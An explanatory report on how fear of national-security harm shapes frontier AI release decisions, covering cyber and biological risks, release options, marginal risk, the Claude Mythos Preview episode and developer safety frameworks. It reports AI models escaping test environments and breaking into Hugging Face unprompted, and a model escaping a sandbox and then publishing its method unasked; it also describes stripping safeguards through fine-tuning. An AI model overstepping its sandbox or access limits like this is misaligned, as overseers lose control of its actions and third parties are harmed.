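# How fear of national-security harm shapes the release of frontier AI models

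## The harms, the models and the choices about release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. A single frontier model can write software, answer graduate-level science questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. In April 2026 the US developer Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because the model was skilled at hacking. Since then, much of the argument over releasing frontier models has been about whether they could help someone do enough damage to threaten a country. Companies' and officials' beliefs about this risk now affect which models the public can use, how soon, and on what terms.

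The definition is relative, so the set of frontier models keeps changing. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly in the lead, and also counts Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI among the builders. Lawmakers want a measurable threshold and have mostly settled on computing power. California's SB 53 (2025), which makes large developers publish how they manage severe risks, applies to general models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" at a tenth of that. Computing power is easy to count before training starts, but it is a crude guide to a model's ability. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, point out that the link between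 the two changes as training methods improve, so a later model can do more with less computing power. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks too.

### Three kinds of harm

A national-security harm is damage large enough to concern a state's defence or basic functioning. Scams, fake images and lost jobs are real harms from AI, but they fall outside the term. There is no agreed figure for "large enough". One marker is the threshold for "catastrophic risk" in California's law, which is more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The law does not use national security as a threshold, but the dangers it lists are close to the ones that dominate the release debate.

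The most familiar harm is a cyberattack on infrastructure, in which someone breaks into the computers that run a power grid, a hospital or a bank. In November 2025 one developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80 to 90% of the work of an intrusion, with people stepping in only at critical decisions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, recounts the case. A similar intrusion against a regional power company, intended to cause a long blackout, would be a national-security harm, but it might not count under SB 53. The law's cyber clause covers attacks that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight, and in the reported case people were involved in the critical decisions.

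The worry about biological and chemical weapons is that a model could stand in for the expert a would-be attacker lacks, by explaining the science and helping when laboratory work goes wrong. Researchers have used an AI model trained on biological data to generate a significantly modified virus from scratch, although it infects bacteria and not people. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice build a weapon. Bengio and colleagues say it is hard to assess how much the difficulty of getting and handling materials still holds novices back.

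Loss of control means that an AI system operates outside anyone's control and that regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. The nearest real case came in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced unreleased one. ABC News, in *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment* (2026), reported that the models got out of their closed-off test environment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. They were looking for material that would help them complete the test, and nobody had told them to break in. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, so this falls well short of the strict definition. But it was both a cyberattack and a small failure of control, which shows that the categories are hard to separate. The incident also soon put the expert consensus out of date. Bengio and colleagues, working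 from evidence published before December 2025, had written that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack in the real world.

### Why one ability serves both sides

Many of the abilities that cause alarm are dual-use, meaning they help both people who want to do harm and people who want to prevent it. The clearest example is finding software flaws, which are mistakes that let an outsider make a program do something its owner never intended. To find one, a person or a model studies the program, guesses where it might mishandle input, and tests the guess by trying to make the program fail. Attackers and defenders do the same work up to this point. The attacker then uses the flaw to break in, while the defender writes a correction (a patch) and gets people to install it.

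A system that screens requests has little evidence to tell attackers from defenders when a user asks it to look for weaknesses in code. If it refuses everyone, it hampers the defenders too.

AI models are already good at finding software flaws. In a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, one AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software, as well as some they had not planted. Whether attackers or defenders gain more from this ability is disputed. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI argued that such models help security teams find weaknesses before attackers do and repair them at machine speed, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, is less hopeful, because an attacker needs only one way in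 while a defender has to guard all of them. Defenders also cannot put an unreliable tool in charge of a critical system, a constraint that attackers do not face. Zhang cites early polling in which experts leaned towards thinking that attackers may have the advantage, at least in the short term.

The Hugging Face case supports both sides, because AI carried out the attack and also did much of the work of detecting and analysing it. TechCentral.ie reported in *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026) that Hugging Face turned to a Chinese model running on its own machines. Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more probably depends a good deal on who gets a capable model first and how quickly they can act on what it finds, so how a model is released matters as well as whether it is released.

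### The range of release options

Developers have more choices than the usual labels "open" and "closed" suggest. The table lists them from least to most open.

| Option | Who can use the model | What the developer can still do | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Its own staff | Watch, change or shut down the model | Yes |
| Vetted partners | Approved organisations | Watch use, set limits, revoke access | Yes |
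| Public access with safeguards | Anyone who signs up | Watch use, update safeguards, close accounts, withdraw the model | Yes |
| Public access without safeguards | Anyone who signs up | Watch use and withdraw the model, but block nothing in advance | Yes |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads it | Nothing, for copies already downloaded | No |

Using a model internally is mostly safer than releasing it, but OpenAI had not released one of the two models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, already required large developers to assess the risks of using their models internally.

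A company can also move down the table in steps, which is called "staged release". In June 2026, at the US government's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners. It received approval for a broad launch about two weeks later.

Safeguards are measures that stop people from misusing a model already in service. They include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, running classifiers (smaller automated systems that check requests or answers and block the dangerous ones) and monitoring accounts. The public can gain access to a model without these safeguards by degrees. Some developers let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which means training it further on their own examples. Toh and Jain describe an experiment in which researchers used this service to remove a closed model's protections. In that case, the provider could at least detect the change and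 cut off the customer.

A developer that releases a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, gives away the model itself. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, explain that the developer can stop further downloads but cannot recall existing copies, which their owners can pass on. Owners can also remove a model's safeguards. Researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for under $200 of computing. This costs more with frontier models, because the largest ones need substantial computing power and skill to run at all. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, infer that the danger from those models comes chiefly from well-resourced attackers. They also list benefits of open weights, which include allowing research that needs access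 to a model's internals, serving languages that big companies neglect, and letting defenders run a model on their own machines, as Hugging Face did.

A developer can therefore release a closed model's weights later but cannot take them back once they are public. The "yes" entries in the table need two qualifications. Withdrawing a hosted model ends future use, but it does not take back a flaw that an attacker has already found with it. The entries also assume that the weights stay secret. If someone stole them, the model would move to the bottom row without anyone having decided to release it, although no such case had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025.

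### Perceived, actual and marginal risk

Risk is usually defined as a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. Nobody can directly observe a model's actual risk, so companies and governments act on perceived risk, which is what they believe about the likelihood and severity of the harm. They can overestimate or underestimate both. Testing only partly closes the gap between perceived and actual risk, so fear can persist after a reassuring result. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that existing tests can show an AI system to be dangerous but cannot show it to be safe.

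Marginal risk is the harm a model adds beyond the harm people could already do with other tools, including other models. It equals the expected harm if the developer releases the model minus the expected harm if the developer does not.

A model's marginal risk, the harm its release would add, can differ greatly from its capability, as an invented example shows. A company builds a model called Heron, which finds 90 of the 100 flaws hidden in a test program. A few years earlier no tool found more than 10, so the result alarms an official. But attackers can already use three other models, one of them downloadable, and each finds 88. Suppose attackers would cause 50 serious break-ins next year if the company withheld Heron and 51 if it released it. Heron is very capable and the total risk is high, but its marginal risk is one break-in. Now suppose the other models find only 10 flaws, and there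 would be 8 break-ins without Heron and 51 with it. The marginal risk is then 43 break-ins, although Heron's test score is still 90. If hospitals and banks could use Heron first and patched the flaws it found, its release could even reduce the number of break-ins, making the marginal risk negative.

The second number in the subtraction is hard to estimate in practice because it describes a world that never happens. Zhang notes that analysts need a shared baseline and often cannot agree on one. When OpenAI prepared to release the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it found the model only 1.2 percentage points behind one of its leading closed models on a test of practical biological knowledge. Other companies' open-weight models did about as well as gpt-oss-120b. Despite these small differences, OpenAI's researchers concluded that the release could add new biological capabilities. In 2024,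 Kapoor and colleagues looked at seven kinds of misuse and found that past studies had mostly failed to assess marginal risk clearly. Those studies predate every model now at the frontier, so the finding is better evidence that marginal risk is hard to measure than of how dangerous today's models are.

The concept of judging each release by the risk it adds is also flawed, because small increases can accumulate. If twenty developers each release a model that adds one break-in to the previous total, every release looks harmless, but together they add twenty break-ins. Bengio and colleagues warn about this build-up, and SB 53 partly guards against it. The law disregards the risk from information a model gives out if the public can already get much the same information from another source, but that source cannot be a foundation model, the broad class that includes frontier models. A developer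 therefore cannot excuse its model's dangerous answers by showing that a competitor's model gives them too.

### Two ways to be wrong

A release decision can go wrong if the developer or the government restricts a model that adds little risk, or if someone releases a model that adds a lot of risk.

Needless restriction hurts the people who would have used the model well. A hospital's security staff may never find a flaw in their own system, and researchers may have to make do with a weaker tool. The developer loses revenue, while attackers lose little, since by assumption they have something nearly as good. Most of this harm goes unnoticed because nobody reports on patches that were never made.

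Most of the harm from a dangerous release falls on people who usually had no say in it. The developer may face lawsuits and damage to its reputation, but these would hardly match the harm of a blackout or an epidemic. If the weights are open, the harm can also keep growing, because every later attacker has the same copy.

A company that holds back a model can still release it later, but defenders who get it six months late will have been exposed for six months. The case for caution is still strong for open weights, which cannot be recalled once released, and much weaker for hosted access, which a company can withdraw within hours. Evidence about the risks also arrives slowly. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while governments that wait for proof may leave people unprotected. Which risk a decision-maker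 accepts probably depends on which mistake they would be blamed for.

### Who decides

Developers decide first whether to release a model, since they hold the weights and run the tests. Governments can also test models, ask for a delay, or forbid access. The United States forbade access for a time in June 2026, when it used export controls against two Anthropic models.

Many customers run models on computers rented from cloud providers. A provider that hosts open-weight models knows which ones its customers are using and can help monitor their use, a power the developer has lost. Investors have a less direct influence. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and its funders affect how long a company can afford to hold back the finished model.

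Infrastructure operators run the systems that attackers would target. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among those that might get access to powerful models for defence. These operators don't choose when a model is released, but they decide whether to use it and how soon to install the patches it makes possible.

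## How a model comes to be seen as a national-security threat

Few of the people who worry about a frontier model have tested it. A finance minister or a bank's chief executive usually hears about its dangers from someone else, most often the company that built it. Their beliefs depend on which signals reach them and how much of each they can check.

### Where the belief starts

A developer's own warning usually comes first, because for weeks or months hardly anyone else has the model. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. OpenAI rated it the first of its models with "high" cyber capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous abilities. Outsiders had to take the rating largely on trust, but they could try the model themselves.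 When a developer withholds a model, it gives people the most reason to be alarmed and also prevents them from making this check.

Test results look more solid, but outsiders can repeat a test only if they have the model, and the results can be hard to interpret. Claude Mythos Preview solved all 35 hacking challenges that Anthropic gave it from Cybench, a public test set. However, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report on the model, says that Cybench is now too easy to reveal much about frontier models.

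Officials may also get a private briefing or demonstration. They can ask questions, but they mostly see what the presenter chooses to show them. Everyone else learns only that a meeting took place, and may treat that as evidence that the model is dangerous.

A leaked document can seem more honest than a press release because nobody meant to publish it. Even when readers can confirm that the document is genuine, its claims may be false.

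Incidents are probably the most persuasive signal, but the developer often holds the records. Anthropic reported that a group sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to try to infiltrate about 30 organisations. The victims could examine their own systems, but only Anthropic could see the accounts, so the public had to rely on the company to say who was behind them and how much the model had helped. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was easier to check, because Hugging Face had itself detected and analysed the attack.

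### The announcement of Claude Mythos Preview

The public first learned of Mythos by accident. Anthropic had left nearly 3,000 unpublished files in a data store that anyone could search, because its publishing software made new files public unless a user changed the setting. On 26 March 2026 Nolan reported on one of them, a draft announcement in which Anthropic called the model "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". The company expected a wave of models that would exploit software flaws faster than defenders could respond, and it planned to let defenders use this one first. It also said the model was expensive to run and not ready for general release.

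Anthropic blamed the leak on human error and confirmed it was testing a model it considered "a step change". The leaked draft already had headings and a publication date, so the leak mostly brought forward a warning the company already planned to publish.

Anthropic gave its official warning on 7 April in *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced a programme to give selected organisations access to Mythos Preview for defensive work. Anthropic wrote that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It expected such abilities to spread before long, possibly to people who would not use them safely, and warned that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe. It also concluded that the United States and its allies must keep a "decisive lead" in AI.

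*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the evidence in more detail. The Anthropic researchers gave the model a program's source code on an isolated machine and asked it to find a security flaw. The model searched without further help and wrote a report, which another copy of the model reviewed. It found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash machines remotely. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library. Anthropic gave both as leading examples in its announcement, but the researchers did not consider the FFmpeg flaw critical and thought it would be hard to exploit.

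The more worrying results involved exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training also asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and found a working one the next morning.

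Anthropic explained in the system card that almost all of the 181 successes in the Firefox test relied on the same two flaws, which already had patches, and that the test used one component of Firefox without the browser's other defences. The researchers had therefore found that the model could reliably pick out the most useful flaws and exploit them, not that there were 181 ways into an up-to-date browser. The model stayed well ahead of earlier models when they removed those two flaws.

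Outsiders could check only a small part of this. More than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so Carlini and colleagues withheld the details and acknowledged that this made some of their claims "difficult to verify". They instead published cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints of the withheld files. Anyone who later sees a file can check it against its hash to confirm that Anthropic already had it in April. Until they see the file, outsiders can't tell from the hash whether it describes a real flaw.

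The count of "thousands" also depended heavily on the model's own severity ratings. Security contractors had reviewed 198 of its reports and gave exactly the same rating in 89% of them. But Anthropic sent the contractors the flaws that looked most severe, so that rate may not hold for the rest.

Some outsiders tested an early version of the model before the announcement. It completed a simulated attack that would take an expert more than ten hours, on a corporate network that nobody was defending. It failed in a simulation of the systems that run industrial equipment, and it found no new way out of a well-configured, up-to-date sandbox (a sealed-off testing environment). In one of Anthropic's own tests, an early version did escape from a sandbox when told to try. It then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked.

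Anthropic decided against a general release, largely because of the model's cyber abilities. It noted in the system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules on catastrophic risk, did not require this. It also concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. This conclusion conflicts less with the public warning than it seems to, because the assessment covered chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated AI research, and had no heading for cyberattacks. Still, an official who read only the announcement would have been more frightened than one who also read the system card.

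The same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of several of the largest US banks to an urgent meeting about the model, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reports that Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, played down the meeting by pointing out that the bankers were already in town. But Hassett told Fox News that Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic acknowledged talks with US officials but presented the decision as its own.

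The meeting took place even though the Pentagon was in open conflict with Anthropic. It had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" in a dispute over Anthropic's refusal to let its models serve mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* reports that other agencies still wanted Mythos and that the White House was discussing terms. One official said that a department worried about Chinese attacks on the energy grid would not care much about the Pentagon's dispute.

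Foreign officials had less information. The apparent urgency of the US meeting helped put them on high alert, according to The Star's *Mythos AI sparks fear and confusion among global finance elite* (2026), but they did not know enough to judge how big an advance Mythos was. At the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund and World Bank the following week, Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, called it "a very serious challenge for all of us". The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026) reports that most European regulators had been unable to test the model. "If what they say is true then it is obviously serious," one European bank executive said, but added that it was too early to know. Tiff Macklem, the governor of the Bank of Canada, also thought nobody yet knew the full implications, Lord (2026) reported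 for The Canadian Press.

### Three explanations of the alarm

Psychologists have long studied why some dangers frighten people more than others that kill as many. In *Perception of risk*, Slovic (1987) reviewed studies in which people rated hazards, from bicycles to nuclear power, on many characteristics. Two clusters of these characteristics explained much of the pattern in the ratings. "Dread" is high when a hazard seems uncontrollable, potentially catastrophic and unfair in whom it hurts. "Unknown risk" is high when a hazard is new, hard to observe, slow to show its effects and poorly understood by scientists. Laypeople's fear followed dread most closely, while experts' ratings followed expected annual deaths. Slovic also argued that a small accident can cause great alarm if people think it signals worse to come. Nearly forty years after the first ratings, Americans ranked hazards in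 almost the same order, and dread mattered more than before.

Mythos fits this account well in some respects. Depositors cannot control whether the banking system fails, and almost nobody could observe the model. Anthropic also presented it as a signal, the first of many such models. But dread does not explain the timing. GPT-5.3-Codex had similar frightening features in February, but The Irish Times reported that in early April most policymakers still expected to spend the spring meetings on the Middle East, private credit and government debt. The people who sounded most alarmed were central bankers and regulators, whose job is to assess risk, though few of them are experts on AI.

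*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) focuses on how alarm spreads from person to person. It starts from the availability heuristic, people's habit of judging an event more likely when examples come easily to mind. Each person who voices a fear makes it easier for others to think of, and so makes it seem more plausible. In an informational cascade, people who know little about a danger take other people's apparent beliefs as evidence, which is often reasonable. In a reputational cascade, people repeat a belief or hide their doubts because they want approval. Kuran and Sunstein give the example of an official who thinks a waste spill is harmless but avoids saying so in case the public later decides otherwise, which they call "reputational insurance".

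As some doubters go quiet, the others meet fewer people who agree with them and start to wonder whether they have missed something. A false belief can last a long time this way. But Kuran and Sunstein do not think cascades are always harmful, since a cascade can also get a sluggish public to face a real problem.

The spread of alarm from Washington to other capitals looks a lot like an informational cascade. Foreign officials could not test the model, so they treated the Treasury meeting as evidence about it. Bessent and Powell may have had good information, but most of the people reacting to their meeting did not. The evidence for a reputational cascade is thinner. Regulators had a reason to sound worried, since dismissing Mythos and being wrong would have had serious consequences for them, but there is little sign that officials were hiding private doubts. Sceptics kept speaking up for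 months. Cascade theory also does little to explain why the first people in the chain, who in this case were researchers who had used the model, became alarmed.

*Security* (Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, 1998) sets out securitisation, a theory from international relations in which an issue becomes a security issue through what people say about it. Someone presents the issue as a threat to the survival of something valuable, such as a state or an economy, and argues that the threat justifies emergency measures outside normal politics. This "securitising move" succeeds only if the relevant audience accepts it. By design, the theory does not cover whether the threat is real, so it cannot be used to tell a sound warning from an exaggerated one.

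In April, Anthropic made something close to a securitising move by presenting banks, power grids and other infrastructure as under threat, and officials accepted at least part of it. But the emergency measures were mild: the company held back its own product, and officials called a meeting. The export controls the United States used against two Anthropic models in June 2026 are closer to what securitisation theory describes.

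Anthropic is also a slightly puzzling speaker, because Buzan and colleagues expect such a move to work better when the speaker has authority with the audience, and part of this audience had just declared the company a security risk. Officials seem to have trusted Anthropic's engineering while distrusting its politics. During the feud, a defence official told Axios that talks were continuing only because "these guys are that good".

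### What surveys find

Surveys show widespread unease about AI, but few include direct questions about national-security harm. Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*. Some 51% of the public were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life, against 15% of the experts. Slovic's work would predict a gap in this direction, but the question was about daily life rather than national security, and the experts may be optimistic because they work in the field.

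In June 2025, Pew surveyed 5,023 American adults for *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), and 57% rated the risks of AI for society as high. When Pew asked those people why, the most common answer was that AI would weaken human skills and relationships, not that it would cause a disaster such as a blackout or an epidemic.

Security professionals deal with these risks more directly. *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (World Economic Forum, 2026) surveyed more than 800 business and security leaders, and 94% expected AI to be the most significant driver of change in cybersecurity over the coming year. That change includes better defence, so the figure reflects how important they expected AI to be more than how much they feared it. All three surveys came before the Mythos announcement, so they cannot show whether it changed anyone's mind.

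### The charge of marketing

A company that calls its product too dangerous to sell also tells customers that the product is very good. One administration official accused Anthropic of "fear tactics" and told Axios that the company was using Mythos to find "friendly ears in the government", and that it was working.

Anthropic had things to gain. It was fighting the Pentagon's designation in court, and partners that used up their free credits would have to pay for the model. The leaked files also included plans for a retreat where the heads of European companies would try unreleased Claude capabilities, as part of a drive to win large corporate customers. The leaked draft described the model as expensive to run, so Anthropic may have had commercial reasons to limit access at first, regardless of whether it was worried about hackers.

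Some also suspect that leading developers exaggerate danger to get rules that smaller or open-weight rivals cannot afford to follow. The April announcement only weakly supports this. Anthropic invited governments to help assess and reduce the national-security risks of AI models, and suggested that an independent body might take over the work on large cybersecurity projects, but it did not ask for a licensing system. Its call for an American lead in AI was more plainly self-interested, because it is an American company among the leading developers.

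None of this shows that the warning was false. Kuran and Sunstein call people who deliberately draw attention to a danger "availability entrepreneurs", and note that their motives can be selfish, altruistic or both. The accuracy of the claims is a separate question, on which the sceptics had a mixed record.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, evaluated Claude Mythos Preview and found it "a step up" on earlier models (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*). The most thorough attempt to settle the argument from public evidence is Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with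 a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Some of the scores came from the developers, so the estimate is not fully independent of them.

Sceptics had pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on many tests and that no catastrophe followed its launch. Epoch AI attributed part of this disagreement to confusion between two versions of Mythos Preview. Some comparisons used an early version, which was close to GPT-5.5, while the partners had a stronger one. Other comparisons used tests on which both models scored near the maximum.

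The April warning has held up best on the model's ability to exploit flaws, while the sceptics have a better case on its ability to find them. At 21 notable organisations, newly recorded serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of the model, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, a heavily audited piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than earlier tools. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) later reported that Anthropic's researchers had worried most about the model's ability to turn flaws into exploits and combine those into complete attacks.

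Anthropic released a public model of the same class, Fable 5, on 9 June. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) contrasts this with the company's position less than three months earlier, when it considered no existing safeguards sufficient. The release is weak evidence about how great the danger was. The quick reversal could suggest that the danger was overstated, but in April the company had already said it wanted to offer such models widely once it had better safeguards, and Fable 5 came with safeguards against hacking infrastructure.

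Another reply to the marketing charge is that warnings can hurt the companies that issue them. A company that withholds a model gives up sales, and opponents can use its words against it. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported the suit in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices, and the plaintiffs cite company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

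The lawsuit is some evidence of sincerity, because a company that cared only about publicity would have some reason to avoid giving its opponents this material. The evidence is limited, though, because the lawsuit came seven months after the Mythos announcement and Anthropic may not have expected it. The suit also targets five developers, so a leading developer that issues a dramatic warning bears only part of the legal cost, and its competitors bear the rest. Silence has legal risks too, because a developer that hid a known danger could be in a much worse position if someone were later harmed.

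## How developers decide to release, delay or withhold a model

OpenAI first held back a language model, GPT-2, over fears of misuse in February 2019, when no AI company had written rules for doing so. GPT-2 could continue a piece of text in fairly convincing prose, and OpenAI worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abusive posts, or to impersonate others online. It published a small version with 124 million parameters, followed it with larger ones in May and August, and released the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. OpenAI could not withdraw a version once it had published the weights, though it could still delay the next one.

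In November 2019 OpenAI reported no strong evidence that GPT-2 had been misused so far, although outside researchers had found that extremists could adapt it to write propaganda. By then two graduate students had built and released a model of the same size, so OpenAI had less to gain by waiting. Nobody knows what an immediate release would have led to, so the lack of strong evidence of misuse does not prove that the caution was needless. The decision was also hard to challenge because OpenAI had never specified how capable a model had to be before the company would withhold it, or what evidence would be enough to release it.

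### From threat model to sign-off

The leading developers have since tried to fill that gap with safety frameworks, which are company rules built around capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, fixed in advance, at which the developer promises to strengthen safeguards or halt. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

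A decision under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) starts with a threat model, an account of how a model's abilities could lead to severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, far above the threshold in California's law. It tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A danger qualifies only if people could not have caused it without frontier AI, using the tools of about 2021. Because this baseline is fixed, a model can cross OpenAI's thresholds even if its marginal risk is small.

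A model reaches the "High" level for cyber if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It could do so by "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets", meaning systems with extra protection, or by "automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities". A model reaches "Critical", the top level, if it can work without human help to find flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about in "many hardened real-world critical systems", and can write working exploits of every severity for them. A model also reaches "Critical" if it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a broad goal.

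*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, criticises the High threshold as vague and the Critical threshold as extremely high. A model might make human hackers far more effective well before it automates their work, and the framework's wording gives little guidance on that case.

OpenAI's staff then test the model. On each automated test, reaching a score chosen beforehand suggests that the model may have crossed a threshold. The testers use a version that rarely refuses requests and give it the best available tools, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which can ask for slower work such as expert attack exercises or laboratory studies. The group weighs all the evidence, so a high score doesn't settle the rating by itself.

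Under OpenAI's framework, a model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release. A model rated Critical also needs them during development, and OpenAI promised to "halt further development" until it had worked out what safeguards would be enough. The Safety Advisory Group judges whether the planned safeguards reduce the risk enough, and it may count user vetting as a safeguard. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the group's recommendation. A committee of the board oversees the process, and the framework gives nobody outside the company a veto.

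Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy follows a similar sequence but groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, named after laboratory biosafety levels. Under the 2025 version, a model needed the third level of safeguards, ASL-3, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The policy had no equivalent threshold for cyberattacks.

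Google DeepMind has a cyber threshold in its Frontier Safety Framework. In the September 2025 version, a model reaches the threshold if it gives attackers enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale. Google also sets a lower "alert threshold" to give itself time to prepare, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the cyber alert threshold in 2025. Google's cyber threshold depends on how much extra harm would follow, while OpenAI's thresholds depend on what a model can do. Extra harm is closer to marginal risk but harder to measure in a laboratory.

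These frameworks began as voluntary promises, but SB 53 now requires large developers to comply with the ones they publish. Fortune (2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its safety commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. A company can still change its framework if it publishes the new text and its reasons, so the law mainly holds companies to their current commitments.

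### Adding safeguards before anyone has shown the danger

Tests often fail to show clearly whether a model has crossed a threshold. In that case, a company may add the safeguards for that threshold anyway, a step known as precautionary activation.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections on 22 May 2025. It could no longer clearly rule out that a model had crossed the weapons threshold, as it had done for every earlier model, though it had not established that Opus 4 had crossed it. It added classifiers to block a narrow range of weapons-related answers and tightened its security against theft of the model's weights. In July OpenAI did much the same with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) describes the agent as having rated "high" for bioweapons risk.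 But OpenAI's position at the launch was that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and that it was treating the model as High as a precaution.

This kind of precaution has fairly small drawbacks, because unneeded safeguards on a hosted model mostly inconvenience some legitimate biologists, and the company can loosen them later. The drawbacks of withholding a model altogether are much larger.

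Precautions can also become permanent. A company can rule out a danger only with a test that a harmless model would fail, and tests keep becoming too easy as models improve. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company was still taking the precaution of treating its newest model as High for biology more than a year after ChatGPT agent. The model scored above the warning threshold on three of four tests. OpenAI suspected that two of those had become too easy to be informative, and the model passed one of the three only because OpenAI counted its refusals as correct.

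One OpenAI model scored 27% on a hacking exercise in August 2025, and another scored 76% in November. By December, the company had therefore also begun planning as though each new model could reach High capability in cyber, Axios reported.

### The release of GPT-6 Astra

Within a year, OpenAI had a model that might have reached the next threshold. On 6 August 2026, it concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, which was still in development. It published that conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and stopped any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

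OpenAI had already slowed down for a different reason, after its models broke into Hugging Face in July. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward, on its latest models intended for release. It said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it was using the time to isolate its test environments and extend its monitoring, which takes roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored. The largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

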